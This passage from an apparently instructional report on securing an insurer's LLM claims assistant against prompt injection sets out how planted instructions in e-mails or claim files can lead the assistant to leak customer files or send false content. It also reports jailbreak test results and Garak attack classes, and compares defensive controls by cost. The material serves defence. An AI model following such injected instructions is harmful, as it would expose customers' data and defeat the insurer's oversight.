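That weakness matters to the insurer because its typical error is a missed exclusion. The insurer could have ordinary software display the policy's full exclusions beside every answer about cover, whatever the model selects. The remaining risk is that the search finds the wrong policy or the employee doesn't read the exclusions. For claims processing, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend separating advice from the authority to make transactions, so that a wrong answer can't by itself release a payment.

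### Limiting what the assistant can do

OWASP's *2. Input threats*, from its AI security guidance, describes seven layers of protection against prompt injection. The first is the model's own training and instructions, and the second is filtering. The other five are meant to limit the damage once an injection has succeeded. They are human approval, automated checks on behaviour, and three degrees of least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights it needs.

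In the first degree of restriction, the assistant has the same rights as the person it serves. In the second, it has only the rights its task requires, so an assistant that summarises e-mail can read messages but not send them. In the third, its rights change as it works, and it might lose the ability to send once outside text enters the conversation. Each degree is tighter than the last and harder to specify, because developers don't always know in advance what a task will need.

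OWASP also gives a simpler test, the Agentic Rule of Two. A session should combine at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. A session that needs all three should run under human supervision. The insurer's assistant has all three. Without the first, it couldn't handle incoming mail, and without the second, it couldn't work on claims. Removing the third would limit it less, since it could still write drafts.

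David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail would then lose access to customer records as well as the ability to send e-mail. The rule also guards against harm inside the company, such as a planted instruction that makes the assistant give a handler a false account of a claim. However, the assistant could no longer use the customer's file to help answer the e-mail.

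None of these limits prevents misuse of a permission that the task needs. If the assistant has to send claim letters to customers, someone may still trick it into sending a wrong one.

### Separating untrusted text from actions

A mild form of separation is to mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. This makes injection harder, but the model can still follow an injected instruction.

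Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose stronger designs. Once a model has read untrusted text, they argue, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. | Nothing through those results. | Developers have to foresee every request. |
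| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text. | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an e-mail. | The choice of later steps can't depend on what earlier ones find. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no. A further step combines the values. | Falsify the value for its own document. | The task has to divide neatly by document. |
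| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text. Another reads it without tools, and software passes the results along unread. | Distort what the second model writes. | The first model has to plan without seeing the content. |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text. | Distort the content that the program handles. | The model can't judge whether the results answer the question. |
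| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. | Influence the search that came before. | The reply ignores details that the search left out. |

The patterns protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to e-mail a customer a list of missing documents. Under plan-then-execute, an instruction in the claim file can't add a second e-mail, but it can alter the list. It may also change the recipient if the assistant takes the address from the file, so the address should come from the customer database.

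When the assistant processes incoming mail without a handler, it has no trusted request from which to make a plan. The insurer could adapt map-reduce for this case. A model without tools reads each e-mail and returns only a category from a fixed list and a policy number. Ordinary software then chooses the action. A hostile e-mail could still cause the model to return the wrong category or another customer's policy number, so the software also has to check that the sender's address belongs to that policy. E-mails that ask for two things, or for something not on the list, would go to a person.

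Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications in this way, describing how useful each design is and where it is weak. They argue for the patterns from what each design makes possible and do not measure attack success rates. They expect an assistant that handles a user's own e-mail and calendar to lose little usefulness by planning first, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes. They recommend combining patterns, since a single pattern is unlikely to be enough for every threat.

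### Human approval

Approval puts a person between the model's decision and its effect, which makes it a natural control for the insurer's e-mail tool, but it depends on that person paying attention. If the assistant sends 2,000 e-mails a month that carry customer data to outside addresses, six disclosures a year amount to only one in every 4,000 of those e-mails. Someone who has approved thousands of correct e-mails may approve the bad one out of habit, and OWASP warns that approval quickly stops working when most actions are harmless.

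The insurer could ask for fewer approvals. If 1,900 of the 2,000 go to the address on the customer's record, software can recognise those and let them through. The approver would handle the other 100 a month, about one in 200 of which would be a disclosure. The register currently proposes approval for all 2,000, so the narrower version is a separate option to compare.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution against exempting actions that seem safe. Their example is an e-mail to a colleague, which can't leak data outside the company but can be used to ask the colleague to approve something dangerous. At the insurer, an exempt e-mail could go to the right customer with a fraudster's bank details in it.

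The approver also needs to see the recipient and the full text, not the assistant's summary of them. Even then, a careful reader can miss data hidden in an ordinary-looking message. Reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant.

### Rate limits, monitoring and keeping the filter on

Rate limits slow an attacker down, which gives the operator time to notice the attack. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute. The insurer's attackers need only 200 attempts on average for one success, given an attack success rate of 0.5%. A limit of ten e-mails a day per sender would stretch that to 20 days, but only for an attacker who keeps the same address. If the 1,200 hostile items a year come from 1,200 people who each write once, the limit would have no effect. The team should count hostile items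 per sender before choosing this control.

Account action, such as suspending a user, works against staff and registered brokers. It does little against strangers, who have no account to suspend.

Monitoring can reduce both likelihood and impact, but its effect on impact depends on the speed of the response. An automatic stop can prevent a disclosure entirely, whereas an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late to stop an e-mail. Unusual volume is easy to detect, such as a summarising assistant trying to send a thousand e-mails, but the theft of one file looks like normal work. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts. At the insurer, repeated attempts to send to unlisted addresses would be such a sign. The drawbacks of monitoring are false alarms, interrupted work and logs full of customer data.

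A filter that isn't running needs simpler measures. The Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) includes change control for guardrails, meaning that nobody alters one without a recorded decision. The insurer could also test each path by sending a harmless item that the filter should block. With an hourly test, at most about 139 requests would pass before someone could notice that the filter was off, compared with about 3,300 with a daily test.

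Failing closed protects the system when the filter breaks, but it also lets an attacker halt the service by overloading the filter. The insurer needs a manual way to handle claims during an outage.

### When the filter does the harm

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for AI agents, rates prompt guards as strongly improving security but reducing usability because of false positives.

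Tuning a filter reduces one type of error but increases the other, so the team also needs a way to correct individual mistakes. If a filter blocks a customer's e-mail about impersonation, she can't appeal because she doesn't know it was blocked. The insurer should hold blocked e-mails for review instead of deleting them. At two minutes each, reviewing all 1,089 blocked items would take about 36 hours a month. Staff can speed this up by flagging their own blocked requests, and FINOS recommends user reports as a general check on automated guardrails.

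Redesigning the e-mail tool so that it can't send files to strangers goes further. A missed instruction then does less damage, so the team may be able to loosen the filter and block fewer harmless messages.

### Restricting who can use a capability

Some capabilities are dangerous enough for a developer to limit who can use them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

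OpenAI already had several layers of protection, including trained refusals, classifiers and detection of abuse after it happens. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the refusal layer. OpenAI added stricter limits for higher-risk accounts and at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, planning to widen access for defenders later. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said the aim was to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers.

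The matching rule gives the same answer for two reasons. First, a missed request could do great damage. Second, a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing, such as a flaw in a particular browser, and knowing the user helps tell them apart because the text won't.

A tester could misuse the restricted access, or someone could steal it. Ordinary users also use Astra, which OpenAI (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed, so the barrier for them still appears to depend partly on refusals and classifiers. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including delays to legitimate defensive work.

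The insurer's attacker, by contrast, is an outsider, so letting fewer employees use the assistant would help only by reducing the number of sessions that an outsider's e-mail could reach. But the insurer's dangerous capability is a separate e-mail tool, and if the team removes it, no prompt can make the assistant use it.

### The insurer's remaining threats

The table applies the rule to nine threats. The next controls are candidates, and the team still has to compare their costs and effects.

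| Threat | What the filters do | Reason risk remains | Next control | Evidence for it | What still remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection in incoming e-mail | Miss 10% in testing | Some instructions look like ordinary requests | A model without tools reads the mail and returns only a category and policy number | Design argument from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Misfiled e-mails and false policy numbers |
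| Disclosure to staff without permission | Pass accurate summaries | The text doesn't show who may read it | Permission check before the search | Argument from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang; the team can test with an invented customer | Staff whose rights are too broad |
| Unsafe tool action, such as e-mailing a file to a stranger | Never inspect outgoing e-mail | Uncovered path | Send freely only to the address on record; a person approves the rest | Arguments from OWASP and David C; the team can test the tool directly | False content sent to the right address, or a fraudulent change of address |
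| False answers about cover | Pass fluent mistakes | The text doesn't show whether it is true | Display the policy's exclusions with each answer | Reasoning from the leaflet chatbot | Wrong policy found, or exclusions not read |
| Leaked secrets | Catch known formats | Missed variants, and logs that no filter covers | Keep passwords out of prompts and mask the logs | Argument from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang; a search of prompts and logs can confirm it | Customer data that the task needs |
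| Hostile text in other languages and formats | Unknown | Too few test items, and attachments that the filter can't read | Test each language and format; send untested ones to a person | OWASP advises measuring misses by language | Delays, and errors in the tested languages |
| Cost exhaustion | Pass harmless-looking text | The harm lies in the volume | Spending limits for each user and in total, with time limits | The limit bounds the loss by design | Slow spending below the limit, and outages when the total runs out |
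| Filter off or broken | Nothing | Filter not running | Hourly test item on each path; fail closed | The team can switch the filter off and watch | Up to an hour unprotected, and outages |
| False blocks | Stop 999 harmless requests a month | The filter causes the harm | Hold blocked items for review and release | The insurer's own count; advice from FINOS | Delays and reviewers' mistakes |

Each language needs its own measurement because an overall miss rate can hide a language in which the filter performs poorly. If only four of the insurer's 200 test items are in Polish and the filter catches all four, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for Polish is still 53%.

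Cost exhaustion calls for usage limits because someone can run up a bill with long documents or repeated searches without any single request looking hostile. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend budgets for text and tool calls, time limits, and circuit breakers, which stop a process when it exceeds a set level. A limit for each user does little harm beyond occasionally cutting off a very long claim file. A limit on total spending caps the bill but lets one attacker use up the allowance for everyone.

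### What published mappings offer

Several organisations have published lists that match threats to controls, arranged in different ways. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the first controls to implement for seven kinds of deployment, two of which fit the insurer's assistant. For an assistant that searches private documents, the first controls are access control before retrieval, labels showing where text came from, context isolation and logging. For an e-mail agent, they are limits on tools, human confirmation, careful handling of untrusted content, and transaction logs. Safety filters are listed only for a public chatbot without tools, which can do little except produce text.

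The other lists start from different points. FINOS begins with the boundaries that data crosses, such as the one between a company and an outside embedding service, and recommends filtering there. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) goes through the 18 domains of its AI Controls Matrix, with separate guidance for each type of provider. The insurer would count as an application provider for an assistant it builds itself. CIS adapts its existing list of general security controls to language models.

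The lists have much in common. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, OWASP and CIS all treat tools with too many permissions as a central danger and want a way to contain the system when it misbehaves. FINOS concentrates on filters but adds logging and user reports, and warns against relying on instructions in the system prompt. The Cloud Security Alliance tells application providers to focus their risk-based assessments on integration security, input and output validation, and user protection.

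The evidence for these pairings is weaker than the agreement among sources suggests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that narrower privileges and safer retrieval usually reduce risk more reliably than extra instructions in the prompt, but they don't measure the difference. The FINOS guidance on filtering gives no effectiveness figures. CIS says its guide translates the intent of existing controls, which requires interpretation. In a similar list, RAND, a US research organisation, pairs continuous monitoring with four threats, including prompt injection and denial of service, and supports all four pairings with a single sentence. Such lists may also agree because several of them draw on OWASP's work.

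In its guidance on fixing audit findings, the Cloud Security Alliance asks organisations to produce some of the missing evidence themselves by recording security test results from before and after each change. The insurer would learn very little from rerunning the 20 missed items through the whole assistant with the new control on. One of the 20 led to a disclosure before, and even if none did afterwards, the 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate for such items would be 14%.

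A fixed limit on the e-mail tool allows a better test, because the team can bypass the model and try to send a file to an unlisted address through every route the software offers. If any attempt succeeds, the control is faulty. If all of them fail, the result holds however an attacker words an e-mail, until someone changes the software or the address list.

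## Ranking the candidate controls and justifying the choice

The insurer's team has priced two controls that could reduce the disclosure of customer files. Control A, a second filter on incoming text, costs $40,000 a year. Control B, human approval of every outgoing e-mail that carries customer data, costs $90,000 a year. The team estimates that A would halve the current expected loss of $300,000 a year and that B would cut it by 90%.

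### Marginal reduction, return and net benefit

The marginal reduction is the risk a new control removes given the controls already running. The $300,000 is the risk left after the present filters, so A's marginal reduction is $150,000 a year and B's is $270,000. The return per dollar is the marginal reduction divided by the control's cost, and the net benefit is the marginal reduction minus that cost.

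| | Yearly cost | Loss left | Marginal reduction | Return per dollar | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 3.75 | $110,000 |
| B | $90,000 | $30,000 | $270,000 | 3.0 | $180,000 |
| Both | $130,000 | $15,000 | $285,000 | 2.2 | $155,000 |

A returns more per dollar, but B leaves the insurer $70,000 a year better off than A does, because it costs $50,000 more and removes another $120,000 of loss. A control that does very little can also have a high return. A $1,000 measure that saved $10,000 would return $10 per dollar and leave $290,000 of the loss in place. A team choosing between controls for one risk should compare them by net benefit if it can afford any of them.

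Buying both controls is worse than buying B alone. The last row assumes that approvers catch 90% of disclosures whether or not A is running. With B in place, only $30,000 of loss remains, and adding A would remove half of that, $15,000, for $40,000. If the insurer already had A, adding B would still be worthwhile because it would remove $135,000 of loss for $90,000.

Published returns may use a different formula. Security rarely raises profits, so the gain is the loss avoided, as Infosecurity Magazine's *An introduction to return on security investment* explains. The traditional formula, given in FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction*, subtracts the control's cost from that gain and divides the result by the cost. It gives 2.75 for A and 2.0 for B, each one less than the figure above. A team comparing its figure with a supplier's should check that both used the same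 formula. The FAIR Institute says the traditional formula is easy to calculate but overlooks crucial factors.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) shows the same diminishing returns for a model of a healthcare assistant. In the model, a prompt-injection attacker must first gain control of something that feeds the prompt, and the injected instruction must then work. Nagaraja and Bahsi score how easy each stage is with CVSS, a standard system for rating software weaknesses, and give the whole attack the lower of the two scores. The attack scores 3.89 without defences, 2.22 with guardrails alone, and 1.62 with stronger log-ins, devices and connections instead. Adding guardrails and human approval to those measures leaves the score at 1.62, and Nagaraja and Bahsi warn against "double-paying" in this way.

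The complete lack of improvement comes from their scoring rule. Taking the lower score treats two obstacles together as no harder to pass than the harder one alone, but an attacker who has to pass both will usually succeed less often. The insurer's A removes some of the risk that B leaves, but not enough to cover its cost.

### If the second filter's misses overlap

The 10% miss rate that A's supplier might cite for hostile items would apply to those the present filters let through only if the two sets of misses were independent. In that case, A would stop 90% of those items, removing $270,000 for $40,000, and its net benefit of $230,000 would exceed B's by $50,000.

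The team estimated 50% by running A on the 20 test items that the present filters had missed, of which A caught 10. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) requires this kind of test. It credits a second stage only if evidence shows what that stage stops among attempts that escaped the first, or if someone has tested the two stages together. It gives no credit for a rate measured on all attempts.

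With so few items, A's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which puts its net benefit between about $42,000 and $178,000. Even the top of that range is slightly below B's $180,000.

### How far the estimates can move

The uncertainty in the filters' miss rate gave a range of $190,000 to $450,000 for the yearly loss. B has the largest net benefit throughout that range:

| Loss before the new control | A | B | Both |
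|---|---|---|---|
| $190,000 | $55,000 | $81,000 | $50,500 |
| $300,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 | $155,000 |
| $450,000 | $185,000 | $315,000 | $297,500 |

B is the best choice for any loss between $125,000 and $800,000. A is better between $80,000 and $125,000, and below $80,000 neither control pays for itself. Above $800,000, the insurer should buy both.

The choice of B is less secure against uncertainty about how often a missed item leads to a disclosure. That uncertainty alone gave a range of $8,000 to $1.5 million, and B loses its lead at both ends of that range. If the team has time for one more test before it commits the money, it should run more missed items through the whole assistant, because the result could change the decision.

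B's 90% is also only an estimate, but B stays ahead of A as long as approvers catch more than two-thirds of the bad e-mails. The team can check this by planting known bad drafts in the approvers' normal queue. If the approvers catch all of the first eight, the team can claim with 95% confidence that they catch more than two-thirds. Srivastava calculates that a claim of 90% requires 29 planted attempts with none missed. The planted drafts should be rare and spread over several weeks, because an approver who expects a test will read more carefully.

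Some organisations want more assurance than a positive average return. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption, includes a rule for them, under which they go ahead only if the probability of a positive return exceeds a level they have set. Suppose the insurer applies this rule to each control year by year, and every disclosure costs $50,000. B would pay for itself in any year in which it prevented at least two disclosures, which would happen in about 97 years in 100. A would need to prevent only one, which would happen in about 95 years in 100, so both would pass easily.

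The expected net benefits don't change under the uneven costs used earlier, where one disclosure in 20 costs $810,000 and the rest cost $10,000 each. But B would pay for itself in only about 26 years in 100, and A in about 28. An insurer that required an 80% chance of a control paying for itself would reject both, even though a single disclosure could cost it $810,000. That rule is useful when the estimates are in doubt, but it is a poor test of protection against rare, large losses, because such protection doesn't pay for itself in most years.

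### When the budget is limited

Return per dollar becomes useful when a fixed budget has to cover several risks. Suppose displaying a policy's exclusions beside each answer would cost $30,000 a year and prevent $108,000 of the $144,000 lost to wrong advice. Its return would be $3.60 per dollar spent, and its net benefit would be $78,000.

With $120,000 to spend, the insurer could buy B and the display, for a net benefit of $258,000. With $100,000, it can't afford both. B alone would give a net benefit of $180,000, while A and the display together would cost $70,000 and give $188,000. The smaller budget changes the best choice for the disclosures from B to A, even though the disclosures themselves are the same. Ranking controls by return finds the right pair here, but it can fail when a large control leaves part of the budget unspent. With only a few candidates, the team can compare the net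 benefit of every combination it can afford.

### Delay and lost usefulness

The $40,000 and $90,000 figures cover software and the approvers' time, but not the effect on everyone else's work, which is also part of the cost.

If A also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it will cause up to 989 more false blocks a month than the present 999, which is about 11,900 more a year. If each one wastes $5 of staff time, they will cost $59,000 a year and reduce A's net benefit to about $51,000. B delays about 24,000 e-mails a year. B's net benefit falls to $156,000 if each delay costs the insurer $1, and to zero if each costs $7.50.

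Human approval can also cancel out the benefit of using an assistant. Srivastava gives an invented example of a company that uses AI to handle refunds. The system saves $4 a case, but human review cuts that saving to $2. The review costs $1.80 a case, and the errors that reviewers miss cost another $0.30 on average, so the company loses an average of 10 cents per refund. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help, because the costs grow as fast as the savings.

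If there are too few approvers, the backlog keeps growing. Srivastava's company can review 600 cases a day, so at 1,644 cases a day the backlog grows by 1,044 a day. The insurer sends about 95 e-mails with customer data each working day. If its approvers could handle only 80, the backlog would grow by about 300 e-mails a month, and customers' waits would keep getting longer. The team should therefore check capacity before it estimates the cost of an average delay.

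When nobody can put a price on delay, rating it on a rough scale is better than leaving it out. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate each control's cost from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, daily operations and the effect on users. They give human approval a 4 when work has to wait for it. The scale is ordinal, like the scores in a risk matrix.

A narrower version of B, covering only the 100 e-mails a month to unlisted addresses, would reduce the delay. B costs $3.75 an e-mail, so the approvers' time would cost $4,500 a year, plus the cost of the software that checks addresses. If this version also stopped 90% of disclosures, it would probably be better than approving every e-mail. But it would not stop files sent to an address that a fraudster had already put in the customer's record, and the team has no estimate of how often that happens. B already ranks above A, and a cheaper version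 that worked as well would rank even further above it, so the team can choose B now and narrow it later.

### A study that priced three controls

Few published studies compare controls for an LLM system in monetary terms. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) does so for a question-answering system. The system used a small language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, and retrieved passages from 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers.

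The researchers attacked the system with Garak, an automated testing tool, using five classes of attack:

- personal data leakage, 50 attempts
- injection through retrieved text, 160 attempts
- injection typed by the user, 500 attempts
- divergence, which tries to make the model repeat text the attacker supplies, 180 attempts
- attack generation, in which a second model writes prompts intended to cause particular failures, 25 attempts

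Without added controls, every attempt in the first three classes succeeded, along with 138 of the divergence attempts and one of the attack-generation attempts.

They turned each count into a probability with Laplace's estimate, so 50 successes in 50 attempts became 98%. For the cost of a successful attack, they used a triangular distribution, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They took these values from an IBM report on data breaches. For leaked personal data, the values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each case. In each trial, they first simulated whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a cost from the triangular distribution.

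The expected loss can also be calculated by hand. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, most likely and maximum values. Here that is $185,000, and 98% of it is about $181,000, close to the simulation's result of $181,223. The simulation is mainly useful for showing how often losses exceed a given size.

Moulton and colleagues then repeated the attacks with each of three controls in place. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filtering software, checked the system's answers. Redaction software removed names and numbers from retrieved passages before the model received them. Access control kept the personal data out of reach. The researchers assumed each control cost $30,000 a year.

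| Control | Personal data | Injection in retrieved text | Typed injection | Other two | Total expected loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $181,223 | $73,310 | $53,718 | $5,461 | $313,712 | |
| NeMo Guardrails | $180,077 | $73,048 | $53,613 | $5,518 | $312,256 | 0.05 |
| Redaction | $3,685 | $73,043 | $53,682 | $4,015 | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| Access control | $3,157 | $8,856 | $94 | $6,859 | $18,966 | 9.83 |

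Even the guardrail's return of 0.05 is probably simulation noise. With the guardrail on, the number of successful attacks stayed the same in four classes and rose from 138 to 143 in the fifth, divergence. The simulated loss fell by $1,456 only because the random draws differed.

### Using the study to choose a next control

Moulton and colleagues tested each control separately, but a team that already has one of them can use that control's row to choose the next. With only the output filter on, leaked personal data makes up 58% of the remaining loss, so the team should look for a control on that data. With only redaction, the two kinds of injection make up 94%, and better redaction would achieve almost nothing. With only access control, $18,966 of loss remains. Even if a further $30,000 control removed all of that, it would return only $0.63 per dollar spent, so by this measure the team should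 stop adding controls.

The savings from access control and redaction can't be added together, because both controls remove the same leaks of personal data. Access control saves $294,746 and redaction saves $179,287, which add up to $474,033, more than the whole loss of $313,712. Once access control is running, redaction can prevent at most $3,157 of losses from leaked data, a return of about 0.1 instead of 5.97. If redaction came first, access control would save about $115,000, a return of 3.8 instead of 9.83, assuming the two together leave the same loss as access control alone. The study did not test them together.

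### How far to trust the returns

The high return for access control depends on how the researchers modelled it. They made the personal data unavailable to every request, so the system could neither leak it nor use it to answer legitimate questions. The return doesn't account for those lost answers. The insurer's claims handlers need customer files, so a real permission check would have to give them access.

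Hiding documents also doesn't obviously explain why typed injections fell from 500 successes to none. In their results, Moulton and colleagues describe an additional check that denies or rewrites unauthorised requests. That check might explain the fall, but it is a broader control than the one described in their methods.

The guardrail result is for a single configuration, and the researchers suggest that tuning, broader rules or a check earlier in the process might make a difference. This is a good reason to measure a filter before paying for it, but it doesn't show that output filters in general are worthless.

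The comparison uses equal costs so that the returns depend only on the loss each control removes. Real prices could reverse the order. If redaction cost $10,000 and access control still cost $30,000, redaction would have the higher return, at 17.9, but access control would still have the larger net benefit, at $264,746 compared with $169,287.

The most serious problem is that the study compares a yearly cost with a loss per attack scenario, with no figure for how often attacks happen. If each class of attack happened once a year, the study's returns would be correct. If each happened once in ten years, access control would save about $29,500 a year and fail to cover its $30,000 cost. If each happened ten times a year, access control's return would be 98, and the remaining $18,966 loss would become about $190,000 a year, easily enough to justify another control. The insurer's $300,000 figure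 avoids this problem because it is based on an estimate of 1,200 hostile items a year.

No leak occurred in 50 attempts with either redaction or access control, but with so few attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, leaked data would cost almost $11,000 per attack instead of about $3,000. The total left after access control would rise to about $27,000, still just below the $30,000 cost of another control.

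Every injection in the baseline test succeeded, so the controls had a lot of loss to prevent. Many newer models resist most such attacks, and a team using one would have less loss to prevent. The study is therefore more useful as a worked method than as a source of return figures to reuse.

### Justifications that don't rest on expected loss

Calculating expected loss requires a list of possible events, with the frequency of each and the loss it would cause. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that this is impractical for LLM systems because they are new and complex and attackers adapt. The paper instead draws on more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine, including safety margins, systems that fail into a safe state, and layers of different filters.

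Gutfraind and Bier narrow the list by considering the consequences of failure, the resources available and whether the system faces adversaries. An internal reporting tool with little at stake may need only ordinary good design, such as access control. A more valuable system may justify monitoring and a team to respond to incidents. This helps a team find candidates, but it isn't enough to decide whether the insurer should buy A or B. Gutfraind and Bier also say teams should move towards estimated frequencies as they gather data, because the estimates may lead to cheaper ways of reducing risk.

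**Mandatory baselines.** Some controls need no ranking because the organisation has to have them. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a manager who decides that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is an acceptably low risk. Health information regulations rule that decision out, whatever the manager's estimate. Srivastava's framework likewise applies prohibitions and required controls regardless of the loss calculation.

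A baseline is the right justification when a law, contract or company policy requires the control. It also makes sense for well-understood measures that cost less than analysing them would, as in GovTech's Level 0. But once the baseline is in place, it doesn't help in choosing the next control.

An organisation can also set a limit on the remaining loss, which net benefit can't override. In Srivastava's refund example, the limit is $300,000 a year. Of six designs, automated checks that send doubtful cases to a person have the highest net value, about $2.0 million a year, but they leave an expected loss of $333,033, which is over the limit. Handling fewer refunds with the same checks brings the loss within the limit, to $283,605, but lowers the net value to $1.7 million. If the insurer set a limit of $20,000 a year, B alone would leave a loss of $30,000, so the insurer would have to buy A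 as well, although A costs more than it saves.

A team can also deal with the worst outcomes first, even if they are unlikely. NIST describes four methods for working within a limited budget, one of which is to rank risks from most to least impactful and fund responses in that order until the money runs out. This approach is right when the harm would be irreversible or would ruin the organisation, and when nobody can estimate its probability well enough for an average to be useful.

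At the insurer, the files that could put a customer in physical danger meet that description. They may account for little of the $300,000, but they should come first, and the insurer could deny the assistant all access to them. If the team considered only severity, though, it could spend the whole budget on an extremely unlikely disaster. It should also ask how much each control would reduce the chance of the worst outcome, because a control that barely changes that chance isn't worth buying, however severe the outcome.

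British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive, takes its definition of this standard from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

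This is stricter than net benefit, which rejects a control as soon as its cost exceeds the loss it removes. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides cost by benefit and compares the result with a disproportion factor of 1 or more, which rises with the size of the possible consequences. IMechE's *how engineering firms balance safety measures and cost* repeats the regulator's illustration that spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that would kill 150 people is not.

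The rule suits serious harm to people who did not choose the risk, since their injuries are hard to price and the organisation saves money by doing less. Its weakness is that nobody has fixed the factor. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. A team could therefore pick whichever factor justifies the decision it already prefers, so it should choose the factor and record why before calculating the ratio.

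The insurer could apply this rule to its most dangerous files even where the law doesn't require it. With B in place, A costs $40,000 to remove $15,000 of loss, a ratio of about 2.7. For ordinary disclosures, that ratio is a good reason not to buy A. If the insurer can't keep the dangerous files away from the assistant, and has set a factor of 3 for such harm, it should buy both A and B. The true ratio would be lower than 2.7 because the $15,000 excludes the harm to the customer.

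## Accepting what is left, and when to reopen the decision

Control B requires approval of every outgoing e-mail that carries customer data. If the insurer buys it, the expected loss from disclosures falls from $300,000 to $30,000 a year. The insurer still has to decide what to do about the remaining $30,000, and the usual choices are to reduce the risk further, avoid it, transfer it or accept it.

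Reducing the remaining risk further would mean adding control A, which costs more than it saves. Removing the assistant's ability to send e-mail would avoid the risk, but staff who lose a useful tool may start pasting claim files into a public chatbot, which the register doesn't cover.

Transferring a risk means having someone else pay for the loss. Suppose the insurer had bought cyber cover before adding B, and had agreed to pay the first $20,000 of each disclosure. With six disclosures a year at $50,000 each, it would bear $120,000 of the loss and pass on $180,000. The premium would normally be more than $180,000. Transfer is therefore better suited to rare losses that a company couldn't survive than to frequent small ones. It also covers only the financial loss, and a stranger would still have the customer's file.

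Some risk usually remains after any of these, so most register entries end in acceptance.

### What an acceptance contains

An acceptance needs an owner with authority, evidence for a stated level of risk, conditions and an end date.

In a draft assessment of its own use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the UK's data-protection regulator (ICO, 2024) requires a clear owner for any residual risk. Its service directors must sign off the plans as senior risk owners, which makes it harder for a project team to approve its own risk.

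The authority to accept risk also needs a limit. Suppose the insurer lets R. Hale, its head of claims, accept an expected loss of up to $500,000 a year. The current estimate of $300,000 is within that limit, but the upper end of its range, $1.5 million, is not. The company should decide in advance which figure counts. If it chooses the upper end, Hale has to refer the decision to someone more senior until the team has tested more missed items.

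Once B is running, the acceptance might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | 0.6 disclosures a year, $30,000. Excludes files that could put a customer in physical danger. |
| Accepted by | R. Hale, head of claims, on 15 December 2026 |
| Evidence | Filter test of 14 September 2026. The approvers' 90% catch rate is an estimate. |
| Conditions | Filter version 4.2 and the present main model stay in use. A person approves every outgoing e-mail with customer data. The team finishes 29 planted-draft tests by 31 March 2027. |
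| Ends | 31 March 2027, or as soon as a condition fails |

The acceptance is short-term because B's effect is still a guess when Hale signs. If the approvers stop all 29 planted drafts, the next acceptance can reasonably last longer.

### Controls promised but not yet running

US federal agencies record unfinished security work in a plan of action and milestones. It lists each weakness, the tasks to correct it, the resources those tasks need, and dated milestones. The official who authorises a system reads this plan alongside the security plan and the test results, and decides whether the system may run before the work is finished.

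The insurer's plan for B could have four milestones:

- 30 October 2026: Hale chooses the control
- 13 November: the software can hold e-mails for approval
- 1 December: the approvers have had their training
- 15 December: approval covers all outgoing e-mail with customer data

The plan itself removes no risk, so the register should show $300,000 until the last milestone is complete. Over the 46 days between the choice and the start of approval, the expected loss is about $38,000.

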